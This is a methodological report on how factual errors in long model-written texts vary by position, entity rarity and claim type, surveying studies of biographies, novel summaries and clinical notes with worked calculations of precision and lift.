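# Where factual errors fall in long model-written texts, by position, rarity and claim type

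## What counts as a claim, an error, a position and a stratum

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what comes next, using patterns from very large amounts of text. Its answers can run to thousands of words, and its biographies, summaries and reports often mix true statements with false ones. Researchers commonly call the false statements hallucinations.

False statements are not spread evenly through long model-written texts. How often they occur may depend on how far into the text a statement appears, how little people have written about its subject, and whether it is a number, a date, a citation or a quotation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that one long answer usually contains hundreds of separate facts. Anyone who has to check such an answer would like to know where to look first.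 Studies disagree about where errors occur, most of all about position, partly because "error", "late", "rare" and "concentrated" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

### Atomic claims and factual precision

Take a short biography of an invented botanist, as a model might write it:

> Edda Marwick was a Scottish botanist. She moved to Edinburgh in 1898. She collected 312 species of moss on the island of Rum and wrote *The Mosses of Rum*, which appeared in 1911. Her colleague John Baird called her "the most patient eye in Scotland".

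A checker first splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked separately. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this unit the basis of a widely used score for model-written biographies. *CLATTER* (2025) is stricter and counts a claim as atomic only if it can't be split into smaller factual units with distinct truth values. By that test, "She moved to Edinburgh in 1898" contains two claims, since she could have moved there in another year. *DecMetrics* (2025) also requires full names in place of pronouns, so that each claim makes sense on its own. Opinions are not counted as claims. *TriQua* (2026), for example, extracts only objective statements that an outside fact-checker could in principle verify.

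The Marwick biography yields ten claims. Suppose the checker compares them with one encyclopedia article about her and then searches more widely for any that the article does not support.

| No. | Atomic claim | Claim type | Encyclopedia article | Wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marwick was Scottish | description | supported | |
| 2 | Marwick was a botanist | description | supported | |
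| 3 | Marwick moved to Edinburgh | named entity | supported | |
| 4 | The move took place in 1898 | date | supported | |
| 5 | Marwick collected mosses on Rum | named entity | supported | |
| 6 | She collected 312 species there | number | unsupported (213 species, 312 specimens) | false |
| 7 | Marwick wrote *The Mosses of Rum* | named entity | supported | |
| 8 | The book appeared in 1911 | date | unsupported (no year) | true |
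| 9 | Baird was Marwick's colleague | named entity | supported | |
| 10 | Baird called her "the most patient eye in Scotland" | quotation | unsupported (no mention) | undecided |

Factual precision is the share of a text's atomic claims that a chosen source of knowledge supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%

To score a model, Min and colleagues average this fraction over all its texts except those in which it declines to answer. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong publication year. Omissions don't lower the score, so a model that stopped after claim 5 would score 100%.

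The score also depends on how the text is split into claims. Merging claims 7 and 8 into "Marwick published *The Mosses of Rum* in 1911" lowers it to 6 out of 9, or 67%, with no change to the text. In Min and colleagues' study, people revising a model's splits divided claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. A gap of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come from the splitting alone.

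### Unsupported, false and unfaithful

The biography has a precision of 70% because the article does not support three of its ten claims, but only one or two of those three are false. Claim 6 is false, and the article contradicts it. Claim 8 is true, because a library catalogue confirms that the book dates from 1911, though the article gives no year. Claim 10 is unresolved, because the model may have invented Baird's remark or Baird may have written it in a letter that is not online.

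Min and colleagues use a single label, "Not-supported", both for claims that are contradicted and for claims that lack evidence. To see how much this matters, they took 30 ChatGPT claims with that label about little-known people and searched the whole web for support. They found it for three of the 30, or 10% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 27%).

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) put the distinction in logical notation in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. For a reference R and a claim c, R ⊭ c means that the reference does not establish the claim, while R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts it. Every contradicted claim is unsupported, but many unsupported claims are not contradicted. A checker who counts every unsupported claim as an error will mark down a correct answer for adding a true detail that the reference lacks. Encyclopedias tend to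 contain less about obscure people and minor details, so claims about these may look less accurate than they are, and the distortion may vary across a text.

A claim's truth is also separate from its agreement with a document the user supplied. Suppose a user asks the model to summarize a museum leaflet that wrongly credits Marwick with 230 species. A summary that repeats this figure is faithful to the leaflet but false. A summary that gives the correct figure, 213, is unfaithful and would count as hallucinated in one dataset used in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026).

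Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics, although the Paris Games have since taken place. The answer is factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination by their definition. In work on step-by-step reasoning, "faithfulness" can also mean an accurate account of the model's internal reasoning, according to *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025). This report uses "faithfulness" only in the document sense.

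Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measure the faithfulness of summaries, whereas Zhao and colleagues measure the factual precision of texts that a model writes without a source document. Because these measures differ, a drop in faithfulness towards the end of a summary does not imply that factual precision drops towards the end of a biography.

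### Position and response length

Claim 8, the year of Marwick's book, ends at the 33rd word of the biography. Its word count so far is 33 and its claim number is 8. Its relative position, how far it is through the text as a fraction, is 33 ÷ 45 = 0.73 by words and 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 by claims. The total response length, 45 words, is the same for all ten claims.

In an 800-word biography, a relative position of 0.73 falls near word 587, and the four measures differ little in a text this short. A study that reports errors by relative position and one that reports them by word count can both find a late rise in errors, but at quite different places in the text. Yang and colleagues use relative position and divide each summary into five bins of equal length. Zhao and colleagues instead vary the total length, asking the model for 100 to 500 words.

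A response-length effect can occur even when late claims are no less accurate than early ones. Suppose a model asked for a short biography writes 20 claims and gets two wrong, one in each half. Asked for a longer one, it writes 40 claims and gets eight wrong, four in each half. Precision drops from 90% to 80%, but in both texts the second half is as reliable as the first. This could happen if a request for more words makes the model give finer detail from the first sentence. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in biographies by GPT-4o. Precision over the whole text fell as they requested more words, but the precision of a 200-word section on the person's career stayed near 92.5% whether about 100 or about 400 words came before it.

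Some error measures rise with the length of a text even when its claims are no less reliable. For example, Agnimo and colleagues count a response in one of their datasets as hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated passage. If every claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a text of 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and a text of 50 claims has a 64% chance.

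The position of errors can also change even when the length instructions stay the same. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), a study of models that describe images, found that errors appeared earlier after the researchers cropped the picture or added two sentences of description to the prompt. The model's input is therefore another possible explanation for any pattern in where errors fall in a text.

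### Entity rarity

Entity rarity means how seldom a person, place or thing appears in writing. Researchers use it to estimate how well a model knows an entity, which nobody can measure directly. The usual proxies are the number of times the entity is mentioned in training text or in Wikipedia and the number of views of its Wikipedia page. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views with links from other entities, the number of neighbours in a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) and the length of the entity's page.

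*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts page views only through the end of 2024, the cutoff of the training text it studies. Including later views would make an entity that became famous after the cutoff look familiar to the model, even though it rarely appeared in the training text.

These proxies agree only loosely. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three of them on 35,868 entities: Wikipedia mentions, page views, and the number of facts in a large graph that point to the entity. The rank correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35, where 1 would mean an identical order. At least 15 facts in the graph point to the broadcaster ESPN, but its name occurs only once in the 200,000 Wikipedia articles they sampled. Min and colleagues took the larger of two counts, Wikipedia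 mentions and page views, because either one alone could make a well-known person look obscure. Two studies that sort the same people by different proxies may put many of them in different groups.

All of these numbers describe the subject of the text. Marwick is equally rare in claim 2, which is right, and claim 6, which is wrong, so her rarity cannot explain the difference. A count that varies from claim to claim might explain it. *LMEnt* (2025) counts the passages of training text in which the subject and the answer occur together, and finds that this count tracks a model's performance better than page views do.

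### Claim types, error types and strata

Claim type is what a claim contains or does, such as stating a number or a date, citing a source, quoting someone or naming an entity. A reader can assign it from the text alone. Error type is how a claim went wrong, so a reader has to check the claim before assigning it. *HAD* (2025) includes among its error types factual recall errors (wrong atomic facts that the model failed to recall properly), fabricated entities (names or objects with no real counterpart) and fictional attributions (invented claims or quotations credited to someone real).

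A reader can tell from the text that claim 6 is a number, but has to check the encyclopedia article to find that the model gave the number of specimens as the number of species, which is a binding error. Claim 10 is visibly a quotation, but it is still unknown whether it is also a fictional attribution.

A stratum is a group of claims that the checker defines before checking and samples separately. A stratum can consist of numerical claims, claims in the last fifth of a text, or claims about people whose pages get fewer than 100 views. Fabricated quotations cannot form a stratum, because the checker would have to check each quotation before knowing whether it belonged there, and the error rate would be 100% by definition. Each claim must belong to exactly one stratum, so claim types need a rule for overlaps such as 1898, which is both a date and a number.

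Min and colleagues chose their subjects by stratum, though they did not use the word. Before generating any text, they sorted people into 20 categories, combining five levels of frequency with four regions of nationality, and sampled evenly across them. Their strata therefore contain people rather than single claims. Sampling each stratum separately can give a better estimate for the same amount of checking, provided that error rates differ between strata in a stable way.

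The effects of claim type and position are easy to confuse. All three unsupported claims about Marwick are in the second half of her biography, which could mean that accuracy declines later in the text. But claim type could also explain the pattern, because the three are a number, a date and a quotation, and the first half has only one claim of those kinds. We can't distinguish the two explanations from a single text like this.

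### Two meanings of "errors concentrate here"

A longer text might have 40 atomic claims, ten of them numerical. Three of the numerical claims are wrong, and so are three of the other 30.

| Group | Claims | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical claims | 10 | 3 | 30% | 50% | 2 |
| Other claims | 30 | 3 | 10% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Whole text | 40 | 6 | 15% | 100% | 1 |

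Numerical claims are three times as likely to be wrong as other claims, but they account for half of the errors. The statement that errors concentrate in the numbers is therefore true if it refers to the error rate, but false if it means that numerical claims have a majority share of the errors.

Lift, which connects the two, is a group's share of all errors divided by its share of all claims, here 50% ÷ 25% = 2. Dividing the group's error rate by that of the whole text gives the same result, 30% ÷ 15% = 2. The error rate for numerical claims is three times that for the other claims, but the lift is only 2 because the rate for the whole text includes the numerical claims. With this lift, a checker who reads only the numerical claims does a quarter of the work and finds half the errors, but misses the other three.

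A category of claims can have a high error rate but contribute only a small share of all errors. Zhang and colleagues trained models on altered facts and counted how many previously correct answers to other questions became wrong. When the name of the altered entity and the name in the other question were nearly identical, 63.5% of the answers became wrong, against 36% overall, a lift of about 1.8. Such pairs made up only 0.8% of about 139,000 cases and contributed about 1.4% of the errors. The study concerns retraining, but the same arithmetic applies to errors in long texts.

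Lift also depends on whether the checker's verdicts are correct. Suppose one of the three numbers marked wrong in the 40-claim text was true but missing from the checker's source, as the year of Marwick's book was. The lift for numerical claims would then fall from 2 to 1.6.

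## Texts checked by hand, claim by claim

To calculate a lift, someone must first decide which claims are wrong. In the earliest studies of long model-written texts, people did this by looking up statements one by one.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) used Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3. Annotators labelled 1,908 sentences from these articles, judging 516 (27.0%) accurate, 631 (33.1%) partly inaccurate and 761 (39.9%) entirely hallucinated. When the labels were averaged within each article, the scores had a large peak at the worst possible value. An article gets that score only if every one of its sentences is entirely hallucinated, so the error rate in those articles is the same at every position.

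Labels for whole sentences are coarse, though. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Min and colleagues labeled each claim separately, so they could measure how precision changed with the rarity of the subject and the position of the claim.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

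Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The people ranged from "very rare", with fewer than 100 mentions or page views, to "very frequent", with at least 100,000. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from what they had learned in training, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine. Each prompt was a one-line request for a bio, and the answers averaged between 111 and 155 words, depending on the system.

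The annotators were freelancers who earned $15 to $25 an hour. InstructGPT had split each biography into claims, and some annotators revised the split. Others, who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour test, compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Checking cost about $4 per biography.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
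|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported claims (factual precision) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Unsupported claims | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant claims | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

ChatGPT and PerplexityAI declined to write about some people, which presumably raised their precision. InstructGPT almost never declined.

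Irrelevant claims lower this score, and PerplexityAI's biographies contained more irrelevant claims than unsupported ones. Without the irrelevant claims, precision would be about 49% for InstructGPT, 65% for ChatGPT and 85% for PerplexityAI. Annotators labelled a claim irrelevant if it elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim or if it concerned something else altogether. For example, they found no evidence that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain television series, so they labelled the next claim, that the series is a TV show, irrelevant. In an example of the second kind, a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. Such passages appeared in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, because the system often copied search results that had little to do with the person, compared with 0.5% of InstructGPT's and 1.3% of ChatGPT's.

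Two freelancers labelled each biography in a tenth of the material. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Assigning the three labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would produce agreement on only about 39% to 55% of claims. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether producing one music video makes Chadwick Boseman a producer. Another 21% were due to plain mistakes.

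### Rarer subjects and later claims

ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 biographies, because the 183 people were split into five bands, but the 64-point gap is too wide for the sample size to explain. Gaps in Wikipedia can't explain it either. In a small web search, Min and colleagues found that 10% of the failed claims they checked were true. If the same share of ChatGPT's failed claims about the rarest people were true, its precision for them would rise from 16% to about 24%. Even if the share were 27%, the top of the confidence interval, precision would rise to only 39%.

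PerplexityAI's precision also dropped as subjects became rarer. In relative terms, it fell by half when Min and colleagues scored claims and by 64% when they scored whole sentences. They had not expected this, because PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying each person's Wikipedia page, and earlier studies of short questions had found that access to search kept accuracy steady for rare subjects.

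All three systems were less accurate later in the text. Min and colleagues compared claims by relative position and found significantly lower precision in the later part of the biographies. They suggest two explanations:

- Biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which training texts mention more often than the details that come later.
- Errors propagate, so that a false claim early on leads the model into further false claims.

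If only the frequency of the facts matters, a nationality given in the last sentence should be as reliable as one given in the first, but if errors propagate, it should be less reliable after a run of mistakes. A study of biographies as the models wrote them can't separate these explanations, because the models nearly always put the familiar facts first. Later researchers have tested both by changing the length, context and topic of the text.

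The label for irrelevant claims may also contribute to the late decline. A claim that elaborates on an unsupported one comes after it and counts as a failure even when it is true, as with the TV show. Irrelevant claims made up 14.1% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies and 9.7% in ChatGPT's, and nearly all of them elaborated on unsupported claims. If Min and colleagues scored positions as they scored whole biographies, the labelling rule accounts for some of the decline.

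The texts were also short. In a 150-word biography, "late" means after a paragraph or so, and a decline over that distance is weak evidence about the tenth page of a long document.

### Which kinds of claim were wrong

Min and colleagues picked 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims at random and sorted them by hand to find out why it scored only 71.5% despite having a search engine.

| Kind | Claims | Example or explanation |
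|---|---|---|
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts a number, date or name | 10 | Glover Teixeira's US citizenship dated to 2023 instead of 2020 |
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts the claim in some other way | 3 | a film described as successful that had failed commercially |
| Nothing on the whole page backs the claim | 7 | a film credit for the actress Julia Faye |
| Subjective statement | 5 | praise copied from a journalist |
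| Irrelevant statement | 1 | a remark on how little is known about the person |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 | one award in a table, several in the text |
| Annotator's mistake | 3 | support on a different Wikipedia page |

Thirty cases are too few to rank these kinds. Ten out of 30 is a third, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 53%. The biggest group also combines numbers, dates and names, which a checker would most want to separate. All 30 claims come from PerplexityAI, which tends to copy search results and so made some errors that a model writing from memory would rarely make. Because nobody sorted the supported claims in the same way, the table shows the mix of errors but not the error rate for any kind of claim.

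Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was reliable.

Two years later, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) used the same labels to measure error rates for different kinds of content. The researchers traced each false claim in the 157 ChatGPT biographies back to the words responsible. For example, if "He was born in Ramos Mejia" was false but his date of birth was right, only "Ramos Mejia" counted as an error in the original sentence. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labelled the words first, and the researchers checked and corrected its work. Because correct words were labelled as well as wrong ones, they could calculate an error rate for each class of word. The last column multiplies that rate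 by how common the class is.

| Word class | Share of all words | Share of the class that was wrong | Wrong words per 100 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% | 1.6 |
| Nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% | 5.9 |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% | 5.7 |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% | 2.1 |
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% | 1.8 |

Numbers had the highest error rate by a small margin, but they are uncommon in biographies. A checker who looked only at numbers would miss seven wrong nouns or proper nouns for every wrong number caught. Names of people were wrong only 13.4% of the time, and Yeh and colleagues think this is because the prompt supplied the subject's name.

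These rates are per word, not per claim, so a false five-word phrase counts five times and a false year counts once. Prepositions can hardly be false by themselves and probably appear in the table because they are part of false phrases. Still, these rates are the closest thing to an error rate per claim type among the hand-checked biographies.

Yeh and colleagues also found that errors were more common later in a sentence. Of the first six words, 9% were wrong, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. Much of this difference may come from English word order. Sentences in a biography often begin with "He was" or the person's name, and the researchers counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct. New information, which can be wrong, tends to come at the end. These figures don't show whether errors are more common later in the text, because early sentences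 have last words too.

### Errors sorted without a count of claims

Other teams studied texts other than biographies, but they classified only the errors. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) gave 200 information requests to ChatGPT and to two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's openly available model. Twenty students, half of them graduate students in language processing, marked false and unverifiable passages in the 600 responses, and two students checked each response. At least one such passage appeared in 59.8% of ChatGPT's responses, 64.9% of the larger Llama model's and 70.2% of the smaller one's.

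The students assigned each error to one of six types. Wrong entities, which a reader can correct by changing a name or a date, made up 48.3% of the errors. Sentences that the evidence entirely contradicts made up 18.1%, and statements about invented things 14.1%. The rest were wrong relations, subjective statements and unverifiable statements.

The 48% share of errors that involved entities doesn't show that a checker should start with entities. If 48% of the claims in these responses also involved an entity, entities would be no riskier than anything else. The category is also too broad to separate dates from names, since Mishra and colleagues' example of an entity error is a wrong day in Lionel Messi's date of birth. They left out errors of numerical reasoning.

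The mix of error types varied between models, even within one family. Entity errors were 42.7% of ChatGPT's errors and 55.7% of the larger Llama model's. Inventions were 17.4% of the errors from the smaller Llama model but 9.5% of those from the larger. Some of this variation may come from the annotators, who agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on its exact type. *PFME* (2024) criticizes the six types as subjective and lacking standard criteria, especially the invented, subjective and unverifiable types.

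The results for summaries of novels are quite different. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so that the annotators would know the source. Five models summarized 26 books from 2023 and 2024, and each annotator compared all five summaries of a book with the text, which took about 11 hours per book. They judged whether 3,158 claims were faithful. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91% of its claims faithful, and the open model Mixtral did worst, with 69%.

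Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. Of these, 38.6% were wrong about the state of a character or relationship, such as a claim that a young man's father is pressing him to join the family business. Another 31.5% were wrong about events, such as a claim describing a confrontation that never takes place. Most of the rest were wrong about causes, the book as a whole or characters' thoughts. There was no separate category for numbers or dates, which matter less in a summary of a novel than in a biography.

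Here too the percentages are shares of the errors only. Plot summaries consist largely of claims about states and events, so these would account for the most errors even if every kind of claim were equally likely to be wrong. The classification also leaves out partly supported claims, which outnumbered the unfaithful ones in the summaries of all five models.

Kim and colleagues recorded how an annotator could tell that a claim was wrong, which gives some indication of how much work checking takes. The book directly contradicts 36.8% of the unfaithful claims. For 50.2%, the annotator had to infer the error from the story. A checker who looks up one passage per claim would miss many of the inferred errors, however well the claims had been sorted beforehand.

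### Clinical notes and medical answers

Model-written notes of medical consultations have fixed sections, so they are useful for testing whether errors gather in one part of a document. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments in which GPT-4 wrote notes from the same 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations, changing the prompt or the procedure each time. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two to each note, comparing every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

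Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something with no basis in the transcript. The doctors rated 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Fabrications accounted for 82 of the 191, false or contradictory negations for 56, errors of context for 33 and false causal links for 20.

Asgari and colleagues report that major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). Errors in the plan can be particularly harmful because colleagues and patients use it to decide what to do next. The three figures add up to only 37%, which is too low if they are shares of the major hallucinations, because no other section had a larger share. They fit 40, 20 and 10 out of all 191 hallucinated sentences. If the percentages were calculated that way, the plan contained almost half of the 84 major errors.

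If plans made up a quarter of the sentences in these notes, the lift for major errors would be about 1.9, and if they made up half, major errors would not be concentrated in plans.

The prompt affected the number of hallucinations at least as much as the section of the note did. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes written this way were one eighteenth of all the notes but contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. Any breakdown of the pooled errors therefore partly reflects that one procedure.

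Three studies from 2026 provide further counts from medicine. In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, reviewers classified 1,190 phrases from rehabilitation notes and found hallucinations in 9.0%. The rate was 1.4% with a prompt that covered the note section by section and 6.3% with a single prompt for the whole note. Subtracting these two groups from the total gives a rate of about 19% for the remaining strategies combined. Because the rate varied more than tenfold with the prompt, a rate measured on one product is hard to apply to another.

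*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 responses from a system for primary care in Africa. Evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of them (3.4%). Fourteen involved misidentified drugs or misread abbreviations, eight contradicted the clinical note, and eight misjudged a measurement, including one that flagged a blood-oxygen level as abnormal although it was normal at Nairobi's altitude. The evaluators' comments on the other 20 didn't explain the problem well enough to classify it. Because those 20 make up 40% of the errors, the ranking of the other groups is unreliable.

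*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* has the most detailed breakdown by type of content. An AI system recorded medication histories from simulated consultations on video and got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Ten of the errors were omissions and 36 were incorrect entries, including nine wrong dates of birth, eight wrong drug names and eight wrong strengths or forms. Date of birth is a single field in a patient's record but accounted for a quarter of the incorrect entries, which suggests a high error rate for that field. However, the system was copying information from video and audio, and a model that recalls a date from its training may fail in other ways.

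### Errors that annotators miss

All of these counts are accurate only if people notice the false claims they read. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested whether they do, using chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers read the answers in sections, mostly of a paragraph or less, and marked the sections that had errors. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, searched the same sections for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then judged 834 of the sections again. In nearly all of these, the first readers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

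The second round confirmed errors in most of the 834 sections. A single first reader had caught only 21% of the faulty sections by the medical experts' count and 20% by the fact-checkers'. The missed errors weren't all trivial, since 35% of the medical experts' initial verdicts were for a major error. The first readers had unanimously marked only six of the 1,741 sections with factual claims as wrong.

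GPT-5 caught 71% of the sections that the experts judged faulty and 80% of those that the fact-checkers judged faulty. Its own findings had helped determine which sections were reviewed, which biases these rates in its favor, but fresh runs not used in the selection still did far better than a single human reader.

The second-round verdicts are not conclusive either. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance because nearly all their verdicts were "error". They also read the earlier comments before giving their final answers, so a persuasive but mistaken comment may have swayed them.

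Annotators seem to miss errors in other collections too. Cecil and Freedman applied their procedure to MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers on pregnancy and young adults' mental health that specialists had already annotated. GPT-5 flagged some sections that the specialists had passed, and medical experts judged that 78% of these contained an error. This review used a broader definition of error than the specialists had, so some of these errors were outside the specialists' definition and were not oversights.

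These results don't carry over directly to Min and colleagues' biographies, where annotators had to judge every claim and so could not skim. Hand checking is valuable mainly because it provides expert verdicts like these, but its main weakness is that they are expensive. Kim and colleagues paid about $40 per summary, ten times the cost of a biography. As a result, the samples are small, and the models are old by the time the results appear. The hand-checked rates by rarity, position and word class all come from short biographies written by systems from 2022 and 2023. The later medical counts can't show whether those rates hold for current models.

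Which errors annotators overlook depends partly on their instructions. Cecil and Freedman's first readers did not have to verify references, whereas the medical experts in the second round could count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy. The first readers' labels alone would therefore make citations look less error-prone than they are. If annotators overlooked the same fraction of errors in every group, each group's lift would still be right, although every error rate would be too low.

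The kind of mistake an annotator makes by stopping too soon also depends on what they are looking for. Someone looking for errors will accept a false claim as correct. Min and colleagues' annotators looked for supporting evidence, so stopping too soon would have led them to label a true claim unsupported. This happened in the three annotation errors among the 30 cases, where the evidence was typically missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. Minor details are the hardest to find in an encyclopedia. If they also tend to come late in a biography, some of the late decline could be due to annotators missing evidence rather than to the model.

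## Automated surveys of error rates along the text

Hand checking costs $4 per biography or $40 per summary, so it covers a few hundred texts at most. To trace accuracy through longer documents, several teams have used a program instead of annotators. The program splits each text into claims, scores every claim against a source and averages the scores at each position. Most of these surveys find the lowest accuracy near the end, but the size and shape of the decline vary considerably, and one survey finds no decline.

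### Summaries of one document

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed position curves. They had four models summarize Wikipedia articles of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The models were three small open ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The target for short summaries was 100 to 200 words. The target for long summaries grew with the article, from 200–250 words at 1,000 tokens to 1,600–2,000 words at 8,000.

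The scoring had four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B split each sentence into atomic claims, and a filter removed unnecessary ones.
2. A second model, trained to judge entailment (whether one passage establishes another), compared each claim with the source piece by piece. The claim kept its highest score, between 0 and 1.
3. Yang and colleagues divided each summary into five bins of equal length and averaged the scores in each bin.
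4. They subtracted the last bin's score from the average of the first four. They call the result "sensitivity" and give it in percentage points, so a positive value means that the last fifth is less faithful than the rest.

For articles of 5,000 tokens, a table in the main text gives Llama's scores for the five bins as 0.73, 0.72, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.60. The first four average 0.713, which is 0.113 above the last, so the sensitivity is 11.3. Each bin's score averages the entailment model's scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so 0.60 doesn't mean that 40% of the claims are unfaithful. When GPT-4 judged Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence, overall faithfulness was between 79% and 87%.

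Those five figures probably belong to GPT-4o mini, because the appendix lists the same numbers under that model, and the match holds at all eight article lengths. Two appendix tables give Llama's bins at 5,000 tokens as 0.71, 0.75, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.70, with a sensitivity of 6.0. If the appendix is right, Llama's faithfulness rose towards the middle of the summary before it dropped, and the first fifth scored almost as low as the last. Sensitivity can't distinguish this pattern from a steady decline, because it compares the last fifth only with the average of everything before it.

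Averaging the appendix figures over the eight article lengths gives these results:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth | Sensitivity, long summaries | Sensitivity, short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
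| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

(The five bins are for long summaries.)

Mistral's long summaries are the exception. At four of the eight article lengths, the last fifth scored slightly above the average of the rest, and at two it scored the same. It scored lower only at 5,000 and 8,000 tokens, by about five points. Mistral's short summaries, however, were weaker at the end for seven of the eight lengths, so the pattern can vary even within one model.

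Yang and colleagues conclude that the late decline gets worse in long summaries. These averages show that pattern for Llama and Qwen, but GPT-4o mini's drop was a little larger in short summaries, and Mistral's almost disappeared in long ones. Yang and colleagues base their conclusion partly on plots of faithfulness by sentence, where scores fall below 0.6 by about the 45th sentence in summaries of the longest articles.

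The long summaries were also shorter than intended. For articles of 7,000 tokens, the prompt specified 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the models averaged 751 to 925. Some outputs repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and Yang and colleagues excluded these before sampling summaries of similar length. The curves therefore describe summaries of about two pages without such repetition.

The result for Llama extends beyond Wikipedia. In summaries of research preprints, medical papers and government reports, the last fifth never scored above the average of the first four fifths. In long summaries, however, the first fifth scored even lower than the last in five of the 24 combinations of subject area and article length, so a checker who read only the endings would miss those weak openings.

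### Human summaries and the attention explanation

Yang and colleagues found evidence that summarizing does not by itself make faithfulness decline late in the text, as it might if writers put the main points first and left marginal ones for the end. They compared Llama's summaries of news articles of about 2,000 tokens with existing summaries written by people. Faithfulness in the human summaries dipped around the middle and then recovered, while in Llama's it fell below 0.6 in the final segment. The comparison covers only one collection of news articles and one model.

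Yang and colleagues favor an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the preceding text when it chooses the next word. They compared the attention weights for the first, middle and last sentences of summaries by Llama and Mistral. In Llama, the weight on the last sentence was nearly four times that on either of the others, while in Mistral the three were about equal. They infer that a model becomes less faithful as it relies more on its own earlier words and less on the source.

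The evidence for this is a correlation between two models that differ in many other ways. A stronger test would change the attention weights directly while keeping the source and summary length the same.

They also tried four ways of reducing the decline in Llama's summaries of 7,000-token articles. The most successful was to split the article into 2,048-token chunks, summarize each one and merge the results. This raised the score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75 and cut the sensitivity from 10.3 to 2.0. But chunking shortens both the input and the output of each step, so it's unclear whether long inputs or long outputs caused the decline.

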